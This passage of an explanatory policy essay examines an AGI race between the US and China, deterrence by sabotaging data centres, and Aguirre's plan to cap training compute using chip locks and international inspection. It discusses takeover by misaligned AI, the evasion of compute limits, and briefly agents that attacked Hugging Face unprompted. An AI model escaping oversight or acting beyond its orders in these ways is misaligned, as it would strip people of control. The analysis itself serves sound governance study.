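Abraham and colleagues then let the game run over many rounds. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability *p*, and the countries meanwhile earn something from the weaker AI they have. Let *C* be what each earns when both go at a normal pace, and *F* what a country earns by speeding up alone. If countries stick to one strategy throughout, mutual restraint is stable when

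((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*

With *c* at 10, the bracket equals 16 − 10 = 6. If AGI has a one in ten chance of arriving each round, the careful path has to yield only 0.67 more per round for countries to stay on it. If the chance is one in two, the careful path has to yield 6 more. Restraint therefore gets harder to sustain as AGI gets closer, unless people's estimates of the danger rise too.

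In this model, the first country to race creates all the danger and a second adds none, so joining is always the best reply to a rival that races. If a second racer adds to the danger, as in the two-state example, joining may not be the best reply.

### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He expected billions of automated scientists and engineers to pack a century of military progress into less than a decade. His example of what a technological lead can do was the Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

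Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give a country a decisive military advantage, even over a rival with nuclear weapons. Better sensors might find its rival's submarines, and tiny drones might disable the rival's missiles. He thought Chinese models were at best equal to second-tier American ones, but that China could catch up by building more power stations and data centres than the United States and by stealing American algorithms. In his view, if the Chinese Communist Party won the race, it could use obedient robot police and soldiers to make its rule permanent.

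He also argued that a lead makes AI safer, because the leading country can pause to check its systems and still be ahead. A six-month pause is possible with a two-year lead but not with a two-month one. He thought a treaty would be too easy to break.

The race model partly supports him. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, its lead divided by the level of enmity, so safety rises with the lead and falls with enmity. But some ways of getting ahead, such as denying a rival chips, could also make the rival more hostile. If the lead grew from 0.3 to 0.45 while enmity grew from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader would be no more careful than before.

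American officials have since said similar things. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to get AGI first. The White House put "Winning the Race" in the title of its 2025 plan for AI. In September 2026, as Rendall and colleagues report, President Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Companies also use the race to argue against regulation. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI, which objected that rules on the use of copyrighted material would hurt America's chances against China. Rivalry between countries can therefore weaken rules that might have restrained competition between companies.

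### Whether a lead would be decisive

Much of the case for racing depends on whether the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage. If it wouldn't, the losers could survive the setback and catch up later.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step in capability would bring such an advantage. Imagine that AI progresses through numbered levels. A country at level 30 might overwhelm one at level 15, but it doesn't follow that it could overwhelm one at level 29. The leader would have to get far ahead and stay there, and several things make that hard:

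- Each further improvement may take more computing power and data than the last, while followers can learn from the leader's models.
- AI companies can't reliably stop a well-resourced state from stealing their models. On a common five-level scale of security, people generally put them at level 2 or 3.
- Wars need drones and other weapons in large numbers, and robots that could build them quickly have been slow to arrive.
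- A country that sees itself losing could sabotage the leader or attack it.

The possibility of an intelligence explosion is the best answer to these doubts. Suppose one country is three months ahead when its AI starts to improve itself and progress becomes ten times faster. It would make 30 months of ordinary progress before its rival reached the same point, and it might already have acted by then.

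Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't rule out a decisive lead, but they reply that very fast progress also makes people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no country has the advantage. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from superintelligence. But they add that humans trying to settle this may be like gorillas wondering how people could defeat them.

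### How a race could defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know it. They argue that if China saw the United States about to build one, it would have a strong reason to attack the project before it was finished, perhaps with a limited strike on data centres, because an American superintelligence could end China's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

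They see three ways for the United States to escape this danger, and none of them is comfortable:

1. China might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then it isn't racing, and the United States has no reason to.
2. The United States might keep its progress secret. But data centres and their electricity use are hard to hide, and spies got secrets out of even the Manhattan Project.
3. China might refrain from attacking because it expected to win. But then the race would be close, and neither side could afford to slow down for safety.

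Good security would make an attack more tempting, because it would stop China from stealing secrets that would help it keep pace.

If the project survived, the United States would still have to control the superintelligence it had built. Katzke and Futerman argue that only a very sudden jump in capability could give one country a decisive advantage, since rivals would keep up with gradual progress. But a sudden jump would also leave the least time to work out how to control the AI. A superintelligence that could defeat China's army could presumably defeat America's too. Even if the United States kept control of it, the few people in charge could use it to overthrow the democracy that the race was meant to save.

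This is a strong reply to Aschenbrenner because it starts from his own assumptions. It is weaker against someone who thinks China hasn't yet noticed what superintelligence could do but soon will. That person would want a head start and could hope to finish before China saw the need to attack. Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that China would attack at all. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and a government would hesitate to strike a nuclear power over something that looked harmless. But if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way, Rendall and colleagues think a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

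Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that aligned AI wouldn't make a race safe. They list five ways a race could end in catastrophe: a takeover by misaligned AI, deliberate misuse of aligned AI, a preventive war, a series of shocks that society can't absorb, and gradual disempowerment. If each independently had a 5% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 23%. Solving alignment would remove only the takeover and lower that to about 19%.

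A race would also make alignment harder to solve. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Tests for dangerous behaviour are of little use if a developer can't stop when a model fails them without falling behind. People who favour racing answer, much as Bostrom does, that safety researchers learn most from powerful models. They add that those models can help with the research. That may be true of the technical work, but laws and agreements between countries take time to make.

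Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give each country a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it also gets 3, because its lead may not be decisive, and the other gets 0. They say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy, but with these payoffs a country still never does worse by racing. It gets the same if its rival holds back and more if its rival races, so even slight distrust would give it a reason to race. For restraint to survive such distrust, racing alone has to be worse than mutual restraint, and some of the dangers they describe could make it so.

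They don't say what a country should do if it is certain its rival will race no matter what. They think no country is ever in that position, because its own choices affect what the rival does. A government that races because it expects its rival to race may convince that rival that holding back is hopeless.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum co-wrote the paper by Rendall and colleagues, so it isn't independent support for their argument, but it discusses war in more detail. Nobody can count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so both sides might think they would win a war. Taiwan, which China claims, makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips, so a race would give both powers more reason to fight over it. Rendall and colleagues also note that Aschenbrenner's plan to use the lead to improve safety works only if the leader wants to do that, and they think the Trump administration has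 shown little concern for alignment.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House, Sarah Kreps defends racing. She worries mainly about war, and argues that the danger comes largely from a long period in which nobody knows how close AGI is, because states may then miscalculate. Going faster would shorten that period. In the same collection, Miles Brundage warns that speed is already causing developers to cut corners. If both are right, a faster race might make war less likely but accidents more likely.

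### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues reject both a race and a voluntary pause, and propose that states deter one another. They argue that no state will try to dominate the world with superintelligence if it expects its rivals to wreck the project first, just as nuclear powers don't attack each other because each could destroy the other in return. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and think it already roughly describes the position of the great powers.

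A worried state would begin by spying on the project. It could then use insiders or hackers to secretly sabotage a training run. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think the project couldn't easily protect itself. Burying a large data centre would take three to five times as long as building a normal one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and insiders could still reach it.

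They don't want to leave this to chance, so they propose that states make clear what they would do at each step, put large data centres far from cities, keep AI chips away from rogue regimes and let rivals see enough to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. They see the standoff as a way to gain time for such arrangements, and don't expect it to last for decades.

The two-state example shows why a threat of sabotage might be believable. At the 20% risk, a state that does nothing while its rival builds has an expected payoff of −12. Suppose sabotage would reliably stop the project and restore the outcome to 0, but might start a war as bad as a catastrophe. The state does better to attack as long as the chance of war is below 60%, so a rational government could accept an alarmingly high risk of war.

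To deter a builder, sabotage must also be likely to work. Suppose the builder gains 4 if its project succeeds and loses 2 if it fails. Leaving aside the danger of war, the threat deters the builder only if sabotage would succeed more than two times in three. If it would succeed only half the time, the builder goes ahead because it still expects to gain 1 on average.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that sabotage will keep working. Important projects will get much better security, perhaps with AI agents that find and fix their own weaknesses. Even in wartime, cyberattacks have rarely done severe damage to a chosen target. If missiles were the only way to stop a project, a government that wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous model might fire them. Sabotaging data centres also wouldn't stop researchers from finding better algorithms, which would eventually let developers build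 the same AI with less equipment.

The comparison with nuclear weapons also fails because nuclear retaliation answers a visible attack that has already happened, while sabotage has to come before the superintelligence exists. A state must therefore guess how close its rival is, and if it waits too long, its threats may no longer work. Deterrence also requires both sides to believe in the danger, since a government that sees its AI project as ordinary research won't expect anyone to attack it. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* rejects deterrence altogether, because a state in a winner-take-all contest may see defeat as worse than mutual destruction.

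Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think deterrence deserves study, because it might slow development for a while. A race could also lead to nuclear war, and they can't tell whether deterrence or a race is more dangerous.

### Whether the United States and China are racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that a country is racing if it makes decisions about AI mainly to get AGI before anyone else. In 2025 they thought no country was racing, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers moved freely between countries, and anyone could download many leading models for free. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) similarly argued that China's strategy served long-term development goals. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of a Chinese race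 to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

Some evidence from 2026 suggests that China does take AGI seriously. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) notes that the plan was the first major national policy document in China to mention AGI. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that an emphasis on practical uses doesn't mean indifference to AGI, because the state builds computing centres and funds research while companies such as Alibaba turn the results into products. Alibaba's chief executive has said that superintelligence is the ultimate goal. After two strong Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, came out in 2026, another article in The Wire China called it a misconception that Chinese developers weren't trying to reach the frontier.

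None of this establishes that China's government is racing. A plan can mention AGI without making it the top priority, and a company's ambition isn't national policy. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as talking less about AGI than American ones do, with the heads of Alibaba and DeepSeek as exceptions. According to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), China officially wants AI to stay under human control and opposes systems that train themselves into a superintelligence. In practice, human control means control by Communist Party bodies, so Chinese leaders may have their own reason to fear an AI that nobody controls. But a government racing in secret might take the same public position.

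American companies are racing much more openly. Brookings reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have together announced $650 billion in AI spending for this year. Chinese developers have far less computing power, and the two governments disagree about access to advanced chips, as AsiaOne's *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reported in September. The American government hasn't consistently acted as if it were racing either. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for instance by letting Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

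The gap in computing power could make a close race less likely, but it could also make an American lead look more decisive to Chinese leaders. By Katzke and Futerman's argument, a country that expects to lose has the most reason to steal or sabotage. Chip controls that widen the gap therefore give the United States more time, but they may also persuade China that it has to race.

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" when they met in Washington in September 2026, and the White House said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Analysts told ABC News that the countries share the risk from AI but still compete (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the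 Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). Talks could help if the countries are in a trust dilemma, since each needs some reason to think that the other would hold back. But a government that still thinks it could build superintelligence alone at an acceptable risk has a reason to keep building while it talks.

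## Whether a decision not to build it could hold

Even if two governments both want to hold back, they have to agree on what neither will build, and each has to be able to check that the other is complying. Aguirre (2025) gives a detailed plan for this in *Keep the Future Human*. He wants governments to "close the gates" to AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, but companies could keep building AI that lacks at least one of these properties.

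### Aguirre's plan

A self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is superhuman at that and does nothing else. GPT-4 could discuss almost anything but did little unless somebody asked it to. Aguirre thinks people are so effective because they have all three properties, and that an AI with all three could replace them. His rules get stricter as a system gains more of them:

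| The AI | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three | No requirement | No requirement |
| Strong in one | No requirement | A safety case for some uses |
| Strong in two | Developer registers it | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Government approves a safety plan | Safety case guaranteeing limited risk, and a kill switch nobody can remove |
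| Above either limit on computation | Forbidden | Forbidden |

A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough. If Aguirre is right about how hard control is, nobody could yet write a convincing safety case for an AI strong in all three, so the fourth row is close to a ban too.

The last row depends on two limits. Nobody could use more than 10²⁷ operations (single additions or multiplications) to train a model, or run one at more than 10²⁰ operations a second. As of March 2025, no developer had reached the training limit. About 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can do 10²⁰ operations a second, and would reach it after 116 days. The speed limit restricts how fast an AI can think, so that its overseers can keep up with it, unlike Aguirre's slow-motion chief executive.

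Since regulation takes years, Aguirre would begin with liability. Anyone who built or ran an AI that was highly capable, general and autonomous would have to pay for the harm it did, even if they had been careful, and executives could face criminal charges in the worst cases. Developers could escape these rules by showing that their AI was weak, narrow, passive or small. This gives companies a reason to build safer products, but the threat of a lawsuit does little to prevent a disaster that nobody would survive. Aguirre agrees liability isn't enough for risks on that scale.

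He wants tool AI instead of AGI, such as narrow programs with superhuman skill, general assistants at about human level, and "oracles" that answer questions but don't act. People would make the important decisions. If a system acted alone, its makers would have to state the probability that it would exceed its limits and justify that figure.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known call for restraint, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, is much shorter. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would end only once scientists broadly agreed that developers would build it safely and keep it under control, and once there was "strong public buy-in". The institute, which Aguirre heads, released the statement on 22 October 2025, and Bloomberg Government covered it the same day in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for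 AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

The signatories agree on little else. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and five Nobel laureates. Wozniak, who had said ten years earlier that we want to be the family pet, also signed. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures. Stuart Russell, another signatory, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", because it only asks for adequate safety measures.

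The two conditions address different worries. A superintelligence that perfectly obeyed one government might meet the first, even though it would leave everyone else at that government's mercy. People who object to superintelligence even when it works as intended would have to rely on the second, which lets the public refuse a machine that experts consider safe.

Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) summarises the institute's poll of 2,000 American adults, in which 64% opposed developing superhuman AI, at least until it was proven safe and controllable. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, this 64% consisted of 30% who said never and 34% who said only after such proof. Another 5% wanted development as quickly as possible. The poll also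 found that 73% favoured slow, heavily regulated development of AI.

Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, because about 31% chose neither restraint nor full speed. The institute was campaigning for a prohibition when it ran the poll, and it explained the key terms to participants before asking for their views. The poll is decent evidence that few Americans want a race, but support for a ban might fall if people expected another country to build superintelligence anyway.

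### What the ban would cover

The main advantage of a limit on computation is that an inspector can check a number such as 10²⁷. But Aguirre admits that computation is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Developers would try to build the most capable AI that fits under the limit, as Goodhart's law predicts. He closes one loophole by counting all the computation that went into a model. If a company trains a small model on a large one's answers, the large model's computation counts toward the small model's total.

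Lawmakers could instead define the forbidden AI by what it can do. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* summarizes a bill that Sanders and Casar unveiled in September 2026. The bill would forbid any AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It would also forbid any AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

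The first part covers AGI as well as superintelligence, which leaves a margin of safety, but a court might decide that it also covers models already on sale. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill also bans AI with certain "precursor" abilities, including the ability to deceive humans, which any program that can bluff at poker already has. Aguirre's categories have the same problem. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were general, skilled and acting without orders, so they were arguably already strong in all three properties.

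thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reads the 2025 statement as ruling out any action with a substantial chance of directly bringing superintelligence about. This comes closest to what its supporters fear. But somebody would have to estimate the chance before a training run, when even the developer may not know what the model will be able to do.

### Finding a hidden training run

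Large training runs need specialised chips, which very few companies can make. Only ASML makes the machines that print the circuit patterns on the most advanced chips, and TSMC manufactures most of those chips. Governments could require these companies and the chips' designers to build in locks like those that disable a stolen phone. A chip might stop working unless a regulator kept renewing its permission, or be unable to connect to chips that weren't on an approved list.

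Regulators could also verify where chips are. A regulator sends a chip a message, and the chip sends back a reply signed with a secret key. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because light can't travel further than that and back in that time.

Someone cheating on a small scale would make little progress at first. With 1,000 H100 chips hidden in a warehouse, they would need about 32 years to reach 10²⁷ operations. A government that made its own chips and left out the locks would be much harder to stop. Aguirre thinks software updates could add a first version of the controls to existing chips, but that stronger locks need new hardware. Training a large model also currently requires very fast connections between chips, and the approved lists depend on this. If researchers learned to train a large model across many distant sites, inspectors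 would have far more places to search.

### Better algorithms

Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the leading AI systems improved at that rate, the same performance would take about 1/98 as much computation after five years. The person with the warehouse could then do the equivalent of the forbidden run in about four months.

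An international agency could lower the limit to keep forbidding the same capabilities, but after five years the limit would have to be about 10²⁵ operations, roughly what GPT-4 took to train. Hardware would be improving too. Aguirre reports that the price of the same computing performance has fallen by about 30% a year, so the rules would gradually reach smaller businesses and perhaps people's own computers. He accepts that a limit on computation might not be useful for very long, and presents it as a way to gain time.

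Algorithms improve faster if AI does the research. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) now asks every country to halt "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems. A halt would address the cause of the faster improvement, but inspectors would have to monitor what researchers do with permitted models, which they couldn't do by counting chips.

### Binding rivals

Under Aguirre's plan, the United States would first ask companies to stop any training run above the limit, and say that it may lift this pause if other countries don't follow. China and the United States would each have to decide, for its own reasons, that it didn't want superintelligence. A treaty would then create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the chips would send reports directly to this new agency. Members would refuse to sell advanced hardware to countries that stayed out.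 A chip's permission to run could require signatures from several governments, so that no government could license itself.

Inspections would help most in a trust dilemma, like the riskier version of the two-state example. If one government thought it could safely build superintelligence alone, inspectors could only report that it was cheating, and they would have to do so quickly. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips could pass the limit while inspectors spent six months settling a dispute about it.

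### From tools back to agents

Suppose a company sells an oracle AI that answers questions very well but never acts. A customer could turn it into an agent by writing a short program that asks it what to do next, carries out the answer, reports the result and asks again. Aguirre acknowledges in a footnote that it may be hard to build a very general and capable AI that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training models to be bad at planning ahead, or to avoid questions about what to do.

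A company that runs the oracle on its own computers could watch for such programs, and liability would give it a reason to, but it couldn't do much once people had downloaded the model. Customers also have a strong reason to run them. Keep the Future Human argues that businesses will pay thousands of dollars a year to replace a worker, but not for a tool that makes the worker more productive. Competition would therefore keep pushing companies towards the forbidden combination, even if they all started with harmless tools.

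A narrow tool like AlphaFold is harder to turn into an agent than a general assistant is, because it can't answer when someone asks it what to do next. A ban that allowed only such tools could therefore be fairly secure, but people would have to give up the general assistants that many of them already use.

### Engineered soldiers and the hydrogen bomb

Countries have sometimes declined to develop a powerful technology. Aguirre gives the example of cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, which no army has created, though doing so is probably possible. He stresses that armies chose not to, but admits that the record of stopping major powers from developing something they strongly want "isn't great".

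In October 1949 a committee of scientists chaired by Robert Oppenheimer advised the American government not to rush to develop the hydrogen bomb. Three months later President Truman decided to go ahead. The United States tested its first full-scale device in 1952, and the Soviet Union, which had already been working on its own, tested a thermonuclear weapon in 1953.

An engineered soldier would take about 18 years to grow up, and might then be less useful than a drone. The hydrogen bomb promised an advantage within a few years, and the United States and the Soviet Union each feared that the other would get it first. Superintelligence looks more like the bomb in both respects. But a government with a hydrogen bomb didn't have to worry that the bomb would take over, so governments have a selfish reason not to build superintelligence that Truman didn't have with the bomb. Later treaties helped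 keep the number of nuclear-armed states to nine. A similar limit wouldn't be enough for superintelligence, since a single one might cause the catastrophe.

### What governments had done by late 2026

In June 2026 the American government showed that it could take an advanced model out of use quickly. On the 12th, Anthropic received a letter, issued under the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't sort users by nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the State Department, describes the order as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

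The government soon began to restore access to the models. On 27 June, Ruwitch and Simon (2026) reported in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* that the government was choosing which companies could use them, and that OpenAI had also agreed to let the government screen users of its own new model. Three days later, the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards, according to Miller (2026) in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

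This is strong evidence that a government can stop a company on its own territory from offering a model, at least if the company obeys. It is weaker evidence that a government could prevent superintelligence, because the order restricted who could use two finished models and didn't stop anyone from training new ones. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable AI was available elsewhere. A ban on building superintelligence would face the same difficulty if it applied in only one country.

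The administration's other policy doesn't forbid anything either. In June, Executive Order 14409 called for a voluntary framework in which companies give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. In October the government still hadn't published the framework, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

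Some members of Congress wanted to go much further. In March, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a bill to pause AI development (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). A bill by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

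Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day he announced the proposal. A rival bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have a federal agency publish guidelines for AI agents, but Common Dreams points out that companies could ignore the guidelines. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants an enforceable deal with China, did not endorse Sanders and Casar's ban, though it praised them both.

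President Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI. China called for shared global governance, as *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (The News International, 2026) reports. That week, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked for mandatory testing and possibly an international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

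These are rules for building advanced AI, not a decision against building it. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (November 2026) even affirms a shared interest in "building advanced artificial intelligence", provided it is safe and widely available.

AI companies' promises to slow down are hard to rely on. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the UN Security Council that they would delay new models if they saw a threat. But ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) notes that both companies had released models within a week of first calling to "pace the frontier". They may have judged those models safe, but the companies alone decided whether to release them.

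### Lost benefits, cheats and enforcers

If superintelligence could have saved lives, a ban would lead to more deaths. About 170,000 people die each day, so about 620 million would die during a ten-year delay, though no technology would have saved them all. Aguirre calls slower progress against disease "a real cost", but he replies that tool AI could deliver nearly everything people want, and that AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4. If some benefits do need superintelligence, he says, people can wait until it is safe and "almost everyone" will still enjoy them. That is true if he is counting future generations, but many people alive today would miss out, and Bostrom's calculation is about them.

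Another objection to a ban is that only honest developers would obey it, so a cheat would win. But the ban would hold the cheat back too, because he would have to get chips, electricity and skilled staff in secret. The risk of losing control of what he built might also deter him, but only if he believed in it. Without even an imperfect ban, there would probably be a race, in which reckless developers wouldn't need to hide. The objection gets stronger over time, however, because better algorithms reduce the chips and electricity a cheat needs.

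A ban would need powerful enforcers, which is perhaps the most troubling objection to it for anyone who fears domination. Aguirre concedes that his system looks a lot like nationalising computation, but he thinks it is safer than letting governments take over the most powerful AI. Regulators would see how much computation people used, but not their data or models. If several governments held the keys, none could act alone to switch off the computers that a rival's hospitals rely on.

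Those safeguards don't stop an enforcer from secretly building superintelligence for itself. A ban would therefore have to cover armies and intelligence agencies, which are the hardest to inspect, but Europe's AI Act exempts military AI. Aguirre also supports a more centralised plan called *A Narrow Path*, in which a single international body would do all the most advanced AI development. Inspectors could watch one body more easily than a dozen companies, but anyone who took control of it would have no rivals.
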